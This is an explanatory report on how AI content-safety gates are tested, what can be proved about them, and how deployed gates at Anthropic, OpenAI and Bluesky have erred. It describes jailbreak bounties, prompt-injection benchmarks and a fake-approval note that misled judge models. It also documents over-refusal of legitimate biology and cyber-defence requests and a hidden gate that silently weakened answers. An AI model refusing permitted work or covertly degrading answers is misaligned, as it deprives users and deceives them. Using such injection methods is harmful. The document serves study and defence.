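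With limited staff, the publisher would do best to run the new gate in shadow mode for a few weeks, then review a small random sample of passed items every week and spend a day each term on adversarial testing. The sample will rarely contain a miss, but over a year it can rule out a high miss rate. Reading 100 items a week for 40 weeks without finding a violation would put the share of violations among passed items below 0.075%.

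### When to validate again

Every test result describes one combination of policy, questions, model, threshold and traffic. Changes to the policy call for new tests, and so do changes that look purely technical. For example, given Reiter and colleagues' results, a gate changed to send six worksheets to the model in one call to save money should be treated as a new gate and tested again.

A new version of the underlying model needs a full test even if its maker reports better results. On rules for Instagram, the average F1 of Meta's Llama Guard models rose from .29 in the first version to .61 in the fourth. But their F1 on hate speech, the category that matters most to the school publisher, fell from .78 in the third version to .73 in the fourth. Fixing one kind of error can also increase another. During the development of *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, training that caught more disguised harmful requests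 repeatedly made the guard block more disguised harmless ones, or training that reduced those false alarms made it miss more harmful requests. A publisher that fixes a miss should therefore rerun its tests for false alarms too.

Reiter and colleagues warn that a model's behaviour can change even though the publisher calls it by the same name and address. To detect unannounced changes, the publisher can save a few hundred test items with the gate's verdicts and rerun them every week. If more verdicts change than is normal when the gate repeats a test, that would be a reason to run the full validation.

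The traffic can also change, for example if the publisher adds a language, opens the assistant to younger pupils or switches to another writing model. The flag rate gives an early warning. At 10,000 requests a day, the gate in the example should stop about 109, and random variation would usually put the number between 88 and 130. If it stops 200 requests one day in October, the cause could be an attack, an unannounced model update or the start of Black History Month, and somebody has to read the stopped requests to find out which.

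## What can be proved about a gate

A test shows how a gate handled particular items, and statistics can extend the result to similar ones. A proof covers every item that meets its assumptions, including items nobody has thought of. For example, the publisher can prove that a word list flags every text containing a listed word, because the program compares each word in the text with the list. The proof does not show whether a flagged text attacks anyone.

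### The impossibility theorem

Amer and colleagues investigated when a guard can be exact, meaning that it never misses a forbidden text or blocks an allowed one. In their model, a generator is a program that turns a prompt and a random seed into a finite text. It is "full" if it can produce every possible finite text. A policy is the set of forbidden texts. A guard must always return a verdict. A policy is decidable if some program can determine in finite time whether any given text is forbidden.

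Their main theorem is that, for a full generator, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. The proof is short:

1. If the policy is decidable, the program that decides it can serve as the guard.
2. Suppose instead that somebody has an exact guard. To find out whether a text is forbidden, try prompts and seeds one after another until the generator produces that text. The search always ends because the generator is full.
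3. Give the guard that prompt and text. Its verdict is correct, so the search and the guard together decide the policy. An undecidable policy therefore has no exact guard.
4. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could correct them with a list of exceptions, and the policy would again be decidable. So every guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If it never misses a forbidden text, it must block infinitely many permitted ones.

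Some policies are undecidable. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a command that deletes the user's files is added to the end of a program that has no outside effects, the new program deletes the files exactly when the original stops. A guard that could always tell whether a program deletes files would therefore solve Turing's problem.

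| What the policy forbids | Can a guard or monitor be exact? |
|---|---|
| Texts that contain a banned phrase | Yes, by searching the text |
| False statements of arithmetic, and no true ones | No, by a theorem of Kurt Gödel |
| Programs that would take a harmful action | No, by Turing's result |
| The same, for programs that stop within a known number of steps | Yes, by running them |
| Harmful actions by a program that is already running | Yes, if a monitor sees every action and can stop it |

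The monitor succeeds where the guard fails because it waits until the program is about to take a listed action, so it doesn't have to predict anything.

Amer and colleagues also prove the result for messages that lead a recipient to do harm, but they assume a recipient that carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They caution that this isn't a theorem about persuading people. The theorem also doesn't cover the publisher's rule, because the proof doesn't show that texts attacking people for their religion form an undecidable set. A more basic problem for the publisher is that people disagree about which texts belong in that set.

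### How far the theorem applies to a real gate

Real answers have a maximum length, so there are finitely many. In principle, a guard could check each answer against a complete list of forbidden ones, which would make it exact even for a policy that is undecidable in general. This is little practical help, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens allow about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. For an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the right guard for every length limit, although an exact guard that needs little compute may still exist for a particular limit.

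Limits on a filter's running time create a different obstacle. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, some language models have no efficient filter that can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They acknowledge that the models in their proof behave in a contrived way.

The theorem is weakened most if the guard may refuse some acceptable outputs, and such a guard doesn't have to block everything. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of use, a guard can catch every unacceptable output and keep the share it wrongly blocks as small as desired by passing only texts on a sufficiently long approved list. If the publisher served worksheets from a checked library that covered 99% of what teachers wanted, it would wrongly refuse at most 1%. An approved list doesn't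 work well for newly generated text, because a model rarely writes the same worksheet twice.

Refusals can also do harm. A gate that blocked every mention of race would never pass a racist attack, but it would also block lessons on the civil rights movement. Amer and colleagues argue that a safety assessment should count such losses, because the blocked text may contain a warning or a remedy someone needs.

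The theorem also sets no minimum for a gate's average error, because the infinitely many mistakes may all be on possible texts that nobody will ever request. But a low average doesn't protect against people who look for the mistakes. If 1% of uses are attacks, 20% of attacks succeed and each success is as bad as 50 wrong blocks, the expected loss per use is at least 0.01 × 0.20 × 50 = 0.1 wrong blocks, however rare errors are in ordinary use.

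A buyer can't rely on a universal checking tool either. If a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no program can take any guard's code and always determine whether the guard misses one of them. This is true even of a policy that bans only one word, because infinitely many texts contain that word. A developer can still prove that a particular guard is sound, especially if it is simple.

The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee of perfect enforcement, but it does not show how often the publisher's own gate will fail.

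### Rules that a gate can enforce exactly

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, examines gates that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. The main example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments under three rules:

- Never send personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list.
- Never pay a recipient more than a fixed amount per day.
- Send nothing after the user has withdrawn permission.

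A program can enforce the rules on payments and permission exactly. It keeps a running total for each recipient, records whether the user has withdrawn permission, and blocks any action that would break a rule. The rule on personal data needs a judge, usually a model, to decide whether an email contains such data.

Ray proves that a gate can enforce a rule without blocking any compliant action only if every violation becomes certain at a definite step and the gate can recognize that step from its records. The proof assumes that the gate receives correct answers to questions about meaning. A rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment fails this test because the confirmation could still arrive at any later step, and the gate can't take back a payment it has allowed.

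The publisher would face a similar problem if it showed worksheets sentence by sentence and required an explanation after every racist quotation. Pupils would read the quotation before the gate could detect that the explanation was missing. A gate that holds back the whole worksheet can check for the explanation first.

If rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can always determine whether a set of rules would ever block anything. This becomes possible if the counters only go up and the rules meet a few other restrictions. Spending caps and daily quotas meet these restrictions, so the people who write them can automatically check for rules that never apply.

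### Why the judge limits the gate

For the rule on personal data, the gate can do no better than its judge's scores allow. If a violating email and a harmless one receive the same score, a gate that uses only the score has no basis for treating them differently. The best way to use the scores comes from a classic statistical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For each possible score, calculate:

likelihood ratio = share of violations with this score / share of harmless cases with this score

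The gate should first block content whose scores have the highest ratio of violations to acceptable content, then move to lower ratios until it catches enough violations. No other rule based on the same scores can catch as many violations with fewer false blocks.

Ray tested Llama Guard 3, which outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", on two small sets. One contained 60 curated agent actions, and the other came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads.

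| Test set | Violations caught | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Curated actions | 85% | 9% |
| AgentDojo: 35 attackers' goals, 97 ordinary tasks | 54% | 10% |

To catch 95% of the curated violations using only this label, the gate would have to block everything labelled unsafe and a random two-thirds of everything labelled safe. The false-block rate would rise to 0.09 + ⅔ × 0.91, or about 70%. No rule based on this label alone could catch as many violations with fewer false blocks, so the operator would need a better judge or more evidence.

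The gap between the two sets shows that a guard's limit depends on the type of violation. According to Ray, the gap arises because Llama Guard's categories of harmful content only partly match rules for agents. The 54% is based on just 35 attacks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 70%. Neither set tests hate speech in worksheets, so the publisher can't use either figure for its own gate.

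More evidence can improve the best possible trade-off, but only if the judge uses it. In another of Ray's tests, 123 pairs of cases had identical actions and wording and differed only in whether the instruction came from the trusted user or from untrusted material. Without that information, a judge can do no better than chance, which is 50%. With it, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 97%, one with 3 billion scored 56%, and one with half a billion scored 50%. A lesson plan could help the publisher's gate in the same way, if its model is capable enough to use it.

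Judges are also easier to mislead than counters. Ray added a short note to the violating items, claiming that an administrator had already approved them. This raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges. Such a note can't affect the daily payment limit, because the program adds up the amounts without reading notes. Statistical guarantees don't remove the judge's limits, and they can become useless when there are too few examples. At a 5% miss target, the calibrated thresholds for all 23 judges blocked everything.

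The Neyman–Pearson limit applies to a single decision that doesn't affect later ones, but an agent may try something else after a block. In 949 simulated runs, a gate with the 3-billion-parameter judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and task success fell from 25% to 18%. In 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray proves that two systems can have identical judges and behave identically without a gate, yet need different amounts of blocking to be safe. The publisher's shadow deployment therefore can't establish how much blocking is needed, because it doesn't block anything.

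### A formal guarantee for a classifier

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that a classifier catches a whole region of harmful content. They trained three toxicity classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each converts a text into a long list of numbers. The proof covers only the final layer, which converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

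To define the region, the team ran 10,000 known harmful prompts through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting lists of numbers. The box has a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each number. The classifier passes the check if every point in the box scores above the threshold. Because a larger sum always gives a higher score, it is enough to check the point with the smallest sum:

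smallest sum = b + Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of the i-th number and b is a constant. Suppose there are two numbers, with weights 2 and −1, and b is 0. If the first number ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 4, the smallest sum is 2 × 1 − 4 = −2. That gives a score of about 0.12, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so the box contains a hole.

Every box failed in all three classifiers, even when the team used several smaller boxes instead of one. The Llama classifier had looked almost perfect in ordinary testing, where it caught all 100 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 3 of 100 harmless ones.

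The failures are less surprising than they first appear, because a single box around all 10,000 prompts has to fail if even one of them scores too low. Kezins and colleagues found that some of the harmful prompts used to build the regions scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds, so scoring the prompts alone would have exposed the same weakness. A box also contains points that may not correspond to any real text, and their method can't convert a failing point back into a prompt.

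A pass would also have had limited value. The single box for Llama contained only 23% of the held-out harmful prompts, and a box built from toxic prompts provides no guarantee for other kinds of harm.

The team also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions fitted to the harmful prompts, and calculated the share of each distribution that scored above the threshold. The share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's share to 100%, but BERT then wrongly flagged 59 of the 100 harmless test prompts. These percentages describe the fitted distributions, so they don't measure the share of real harmful requests caught.

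### What a decision tree makes provable

A decision tree is much easier to reason about than a classifier. The publisher can check all 16 combinations of yes-or-no answers to prove that its gate never passes content it has labeled as an attack on people for their religion and not a quotation. The proof holds for every worksheet, but it covers only what follows from the gate's answers, and those answers may be wrong.

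If the tree expresses the rule correctly, a verdict can be wrong only if at least one answer is wrong. The share of wrong verdicts therefore can't exceed the sum of the four questions' error rates, however their mistakes overlap. If the answers are wrong on 1%, 3%, 2% and 2% of all items, at most 8% of verdicts are wrong. This is a weak guarantee when only 1 item in 1,000 is a violation, because the 8% could include every violation.

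Exact logic also makes verdicts more consistent. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) turned a company's guidelines for confidentiality agreements into true-or-false questions and formulas. A language model answered the questions, and a program calculated the verdicts. Over ten runs, 97.0% of the 475 verdicts never changed, but only 92.1% were right every time, so about 23 were wrong in all ten runs. Given the guidelines and asked for verdicts directly, the same model got only 69.1% right every time.

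*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of correct reasoning from bad estimates. Its system uses a language model to estimate the probability that each of several statements is true, then combines the estimates with logical rules. When a user asked how to get another person's official record, the model gave a probability of 0.060 that the request was harmful and 0.107 that the response was. The rule required both to be harmful, so the program multiplied the probabilities, got 0.006 and let the response through. The model had missed the privacy risk, and none of the statements covered whether the user was entitled to the record. The benchmark's label is also debatable, because the response only directed the user to the appropriate government office.

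On XSTest prompts, PL-Guard reduced harmful answers to unsafe requests from 22.0% to 0.5%, compared with 6.0% when a language model judged each answer as a whole. But PL-Guard also refused or unnecessarily limited 14.4% of safe requests, compared with 5.2% for the language-model judge. Its explicit logic made the reasons for its decisions easier to inspect, but fewer harmful answers still came with more restrictions on safe requests.

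The formal rule can also differ from the written one. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a language model translating a policy into logic may omit or add a condition, and that enforcement can't recover an omitted one. *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for fact-checking, calls a valid proof based on a bad translation a "confidently wrong certificate".

Translating formal rules back into ordinary language and comparing them with the originals can expose translation errors. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that turns written access rules into a form that a program can always process. The 31 errors that remained came from misreading the rules, and this check exposed 26 of them. In the other five, the translation dropped a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close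 to the original wording.

If a translation of the publisher's rule dropped the purpose condition, every quotation would pass. Each verdict would follow correctly from the answers, so checking the logic wouldn't reveal the mistake. The publisher's rule is short enough to compare with its translation line by line, but this is harder with a 3,000-word policy like Bluesky's.

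## What gates in real use have shown

Most public figures on gates in real use come from learned classifiers, and the companies that run the classifiers usually produce the figures. The best-documented gates guard against weapons and hacking rather than hate speech, and they aren't hand-written decision trees like the school publisher's. The most tree-like of them is a cascade, which branches on its first score. The publisher can still use their results to learn which errors a company can count once a gate is in use.

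### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The criterion is a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the gate should permit and restrict. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry but restricts help with acquiring controlled chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers of both kinds. Anthropic translates and rewords them to add variety, then trains two classifiers on the results. One checks the request, and the other scores the answer after every token and can stop it before it is complete.

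The two main sets of results come from different versions of this gate. Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for success. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused many more requests than later versions. Anthropic then trained a more practical version that needed less computation. It refused over 95% of attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of testing were on the prototype, so they don't show how well this later version resists skilled people.

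A fault in the surrounding software made it look as if one participant had completely beaten the prototype. The software could still send the user up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A test that recorded only the classifier's decisions would have missed this. The publisher should check what appears on the pupil's screen as well as the gate's decision.

### The cascade of 2026

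In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a cascade that judges each answer together with its request. The first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the activations of the model that is writing the answer. It costs almost nothing because the model has already computed those numbers. If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two:

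final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

On a collection of past attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with an outside classifier's scores than two outside classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with an outside classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two outside classifiers. Both results support the earlier point that checks work better together when they rely on different evidence.

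Anthropic ran the cascade in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared roughly 99% of what it received.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary for a general audience, presents the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries. The paper instead defines it as the share of all queries refused, which makes it a flag rate. With b as the base rate, c as the share of violations caught and w as the false-positive rate:

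flag rate = b × c + (1 − b) × w

If 1 query in 10,000 were a real violation and the gate caught 90% of them, correct flags would make up 0.009% of traffic and wrong ones 0.041%. If there were no violations, every flag would be wrong. So as long as violations are rare, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, and the summary's wording, if anything, makes the gate look slightly worse than it is. But the flag rate doesn't limit how many violations the gate could miss, because a gate that flagged only harmless queries and missed every real violation could have the same rate.

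### Why the older design has two refusal rates

The paper compares the new system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but its final comparison, shown in the table, lists 0.073% for the older design. The table also gives the number of serious weaknesses testers found. A weakness counted as serious if one method got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses | Attempts |
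|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with two classifiers | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for request and answer | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade without a probe | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final cascade with a probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Anthropic doesn't explain the gap, but the most likely reason is that the 0.073% comes from a rebuilt version. For the new comparison, Anthropic rebuilt the two-classifier design, trained it on rules for all four kinds of weapon instead of chemical weapons alone, and set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The two figures also measure slightly different things, since the 0.38 is an increase over refusals without the gate.

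The final cascade refuses 87% less traffic than the 0.38% baseline, but only about 32% less than the rebuilt version. It refuses more than either intermediate system. Its clearest advantage is that it uses only 3.5% as much computing as the rebuilt version.

The evidence on attacks is more tentative. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final cascade and found one serious weakness. At the rebuilt version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but would still have had about a 12% chance of producing one or none. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, but they aren't, because one person may try hundreds of variants of the same idea.

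Results also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the paid program found a universal jailbreak for the cascade without a probe, but expert testers outside the program found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. For the first generation, Anthropic's summary mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty, although the prototype's testers had found none.

### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback

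Anthropic used a similar gate for a much broader purpose when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class and had given only a handful of organizations access, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic released the same underlying model to vetted partners as Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed.

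At launch, the announced classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. If a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app notifies the user. API customers get a refusal by default but can turn on the fallback.

A fallback makes wrong flags less harmful, which can justify a stricter gate. In the earlier example, a miss was as bad as 50 wrong stops, so the threshold was about 2%. If answering with the older model does only a fifth as much harm as refusing, the threshold drops to about 0.4%. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

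As its main figure, the company reported that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this isn't comparable with the earlier cascade's 0.05% of queries. If every session had 20 requests and the gate flagged each one independently with probability 0.25%, about 5% of sessions would contain at least one flag. The company's figure also includes both correct and wrong flags. Because it is an average over all users, a biologist might encounter the fallback all day even if a programmer never does.

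### How well the Fable 5 gate caught hacking

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to build working attacks on known software flaws. The miss rate was 0.7%, but the tasks were plainly about hacking and nobody was trying to get round the gate. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model had often done a good deal of work by then, and a miss rate per episode doesn't measure this delay.

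The deliberate attacks had mixed results:

| Testers | Effort | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions, later extended to some multi-step tasks |
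| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per attempt | 5% of simple tasks completed |

The largest of these tests used Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself. Its participants had no programming access to the model, which ruled out highly automated methods. The AI Security Institute got further in a few days than the public did in 100,000 attempts, although it didn't reliably get the model to complete long tasks. The automated attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, which suggests that the new gate made this kind of attack harder.

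### Harmless questions about biology

Users soon complained about the opposite error, the blocking of harmless prompts. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that this happened to customers and researchers on the first turn of a conversation. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a pseudonymous tester, seconds0, gave 120 multiple-choice exam questions to both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered all of them, but the classifiers on Fable 5 blocked 43.

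| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. With only 15 questions per subject, the true block rate for high-school biology could be as low as about 80%. Even at that rate, a school couldn't have used the model for biology revision, and readers couldn't tell this from the figure of under 5% of sessions.

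*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects results from professional evaluators who had similar problems. About 8% of the tasks run by Artificial Analysis, which compares models, fell back to Opus 4.8, as did about 35% of those on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18% with the fallback on and 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers.

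Vals AI's result on cybersecurity seems to conflict with seconds0's, where the gate blocked none of the computer security questions. This may be because, as seconds0 suggests, the classifier reacts to code and practical tasks rather than to questions about concepts.

In Anthropic's own test, by contrast, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless prompts through the programming interface and 0.49% in the Claude app. These prompts covered 16 policy areas, such as child safety and violent extremism, so they weren't mainly ordinary science questions. The fallback was also active, so a prompt that a classifier passed to Opus 4.8 presumably didn't count as a refusal if that model answered it.

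Whether the giraffe question was a false positive depends on the standard used to judge it. At launch, Anthropic had deliberately set the system to fall back for most requests related to biology and chemistry. The block was correct under that policy, but it was a mistake if the standard is whether the question could help anyone build a weapon. A publisher could likewise make its own gate look accurate by writing a rule so broad that nearly every stop follows it.

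### The restriction users couldn't see

Anthropic at first hid a further gate, which was meant to stop Fable 5 from speeding up the development of rival frontier models that might lack comparable safeguards. According to the original system card, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026) in *10th June 2026*, the system would make Fable 5 less effective without telling the user, rather than switch to another model. It could do this, for example, by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activations. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

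Fortune (2026) reports that a major backlash from AI researchers and developers began within hours of the release, and that Anthropic dropped the covert approach. By June 11, the company had revised the system card, and flagged requests of this kind fell back visibly to an Opus model.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes an apology in which Anthropic explained that hidden safeguards can be narrower and so cause very few false positives. Visible safeguards are easier to work around because people can tell when they have triggered one, so Anthropic expected to need a broader gate, with more false positives, until it could improve the classifiers.

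That is an advantage of secrecy, but outsiders couldn't check the claim about false positives. A developer who received a poor answer couldn't tell whether the gate had interfered or the model had made a mistake, so they had nothing specific to report. Evaluators would have had the same problem, because a quietly weakened answer looks like an ordinary one. If the publisher's gate silently replaced a history lesson with a blander version, the teacher would probably blame the assistant's writing.

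### What later versions changed

On June 12, the US government placed export controls on the two models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't publish the size of the increase.

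According to the same announcement, Anthropic keeps a "safety margin" by setting its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that a small error by the gate, or a minor jailbreak, is less likely to release something dangerous. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. The margin resembles a low score threshold, but Anthropic also widened the range of subjects the gate covers.

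Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) reports that an update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then help people interpret lab results or study biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5. The update came about two months after launch and took several weeks of work, which supports the complaint that trained classifiers lag behind policy.

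The 85% reduction covers all biology fallbacks, and the announcement doesn't separate correct fallbacks from mistaken ones. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests, but didn't include a miss rate with the announcement.

In the next version, false positives from the cybersecurity safeguards fell by a further 60%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, partly because users are now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop ways to exploit them. Some of the improvement therefore came from a change in policy rather than a more accurate classifier. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 adds that the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

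### Defenders whose requests look like attacks

Scale Labs, part of the AI company Scale, studied a fixed set of legitimate requests, whereas the Fable 5 complaints came from people who chose to speak up. Campbell (2026) summarizes the study in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*. The data are 2,390 requests to language models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where students protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, so every refusal was a false positive.

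The models refused 12.2% of the requests, but the rate varied greatly by task:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models were 2.72 times more likely to refuse a request if it contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload". Campbell concludes that the models react to vocabulary instead of intent. But part of the difference may come from the task, since such words are harder to avoid when analysing malware than when reading a log.

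Explaining the legitimate purpose also seemed to increase refusals. When the team removed mentions of authorization, such as being on the defending team, from the prompts that had them, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell suggests that the models treated the claim of permission as a sign that the task was dangerous. If the publisher's gate behaved the same way, a history teacher who added "this is for a lesson on racism" might get more refusals than one who gave no reason.

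Campbell proposes supplying authorization through the system instead of the prompt. The publisher's software could signal to the gate that a request comes from a verified teacher's account. A pupil couldn't get that status by typing a claim to be a teacher, and the gate wouldn't have to assess whether such a claim was true.

The study measured the models' own refusals, not the verdicts of a separate gate, so replacing a classifier wouldn't necessarily change the results. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), the underlying paper, lists two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, among the systems tested. The team detected refusals by searching for typical phrases and had people validate the method. Campbell describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, but the paper's total also includes softer ones, such as advice to consult a professional. The data included no attackers, so a model that helped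 everyone, including criminals, would have had a perfect score.

### ChatGPT and the forbidden names

A much simpler gate attracted attention in late 2024, when users discovered that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reports that the chatbot displayed an error message and ended the conversation, so the user had to open a new one. People soon found other names with the same effect. *3rd December 2024* (Willison, 2024) lists David Mayer and five others: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

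An article in the AI Incident Database attributes ChatGPT's errors on certain names to a hard-coded filter that checks the model's output before the user receives it. The filter affected only the ChatGPT apps, not the same models used through OpenAI's API. Many of the people whose names were blocked had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. One of them, an Australian mayor named Hood, objected in 2023 to false statements about him. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* interprets the filter as a way to avoid legal threats. OpenAI hadn't explained the further names when Cuthbertson (2024) reported on them in *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

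If the value criterion was "do not publish false and damaging claims about this person", the filter covered only a small part of it, because it checked whether the name appeared but not whether the claim was false or damaging. It therefore blocked true statements about these people and any mention of others with the same name. A false claim that identified a person by office instead of name could still get through.

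The filter was consistent, so users who typed a blocked name got the same error each time and could work out the rule within days. They couldn't have found the full list this way, because they could only test names that occurred to them. Only OpenAI could count how many conversations the filter had ended.

The publisher's closest equivalent would be a block on the segregationist politician's name. It would reliably prevent the assistant from writing new speeches under that name, but also remove him from every lesson on the civil rights movement. The teacher would see an error message and be unable to tell whether the gate had stopped the worksheet or the software had crashed.

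### Mistaken labels on Bluesky

Social media platforms make these decisions on a far larger scale. Majumdar and colleagues' study of Bluesky provides evidence on both kinds of error. About 16% of the labels they reviewed were wrong, and the system's F1 on random posts was only .22.

Together, these figures allow a rough estimate of the misses. If 84% of the system's labels are correct and both figures describe the same yes-or-no decision, an F1 of .22 implies that the system caught about 13% of violations:

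recall = F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1) = .22 × .84 / (1.68 − .22) = .13

The random sample contained only 27 violations, so this would mean Bluesky caught three or four of them. The true share could easily be twice or half that. Still, a user who learned only that most of Bluesky's labels were correct would greatly overestimate how much it caught.

Appeals would add evidence about wrong decisions, but only if a company publishes how many it receives and upholds. Anthropic asked Fable 5 users to report mistaken flags through feedback buttons or an appeal form. Its June and August announcements about changes to the safeguards include neither number.

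### What each case leaves uncounted

| Case | What was counted | Who counted | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Extra refusals on real traffic | Anthropic | Which refusals were wrong; misses in ordinary use |
| Cascade, 2026 | All queries flagged in a month | Anthropic | Which flags were wrong; misses in ordinary use |
| Fable 5 at launch | Sessions with a fallback | Anthropic | Which fallbacks were wrong; misses in ordinary use |
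| Fable 5 exam questions | Harmless questions blocked | seconds0 | Misses |
| Cyber defence competition | Legitimate requests refused | Scale Labs | Help given to attackers |
| Name filter | Names that caused an error | Users and journalists | Conversations stopped; false claims that got through |
| Bluesky | Wrong labels, and violations in a random sample | Majumdar and colleagues | Precise miss rate, because the sample had few violations |

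The percentages in these cases range from 0% to 100%, but readers can't use them to rank the gates because the denominators differ. Anthropic used all queries in one case and all sessions in another, while seconds0 and Scale Labs used harmless requests on subjects where refusals were likely. The same gate could score near either end of the range depending on the denominator.

Outsiders mostly measured wrong stops because anyone can write a harmless request and see whether the gate blocks it. To measure misses, they would need a random sample of the content the gate passed. Majumdar and colleagues could collect one because Bluesky posts are public. Conversations with Claude are private, so only Anthropic or its customers could sample them.

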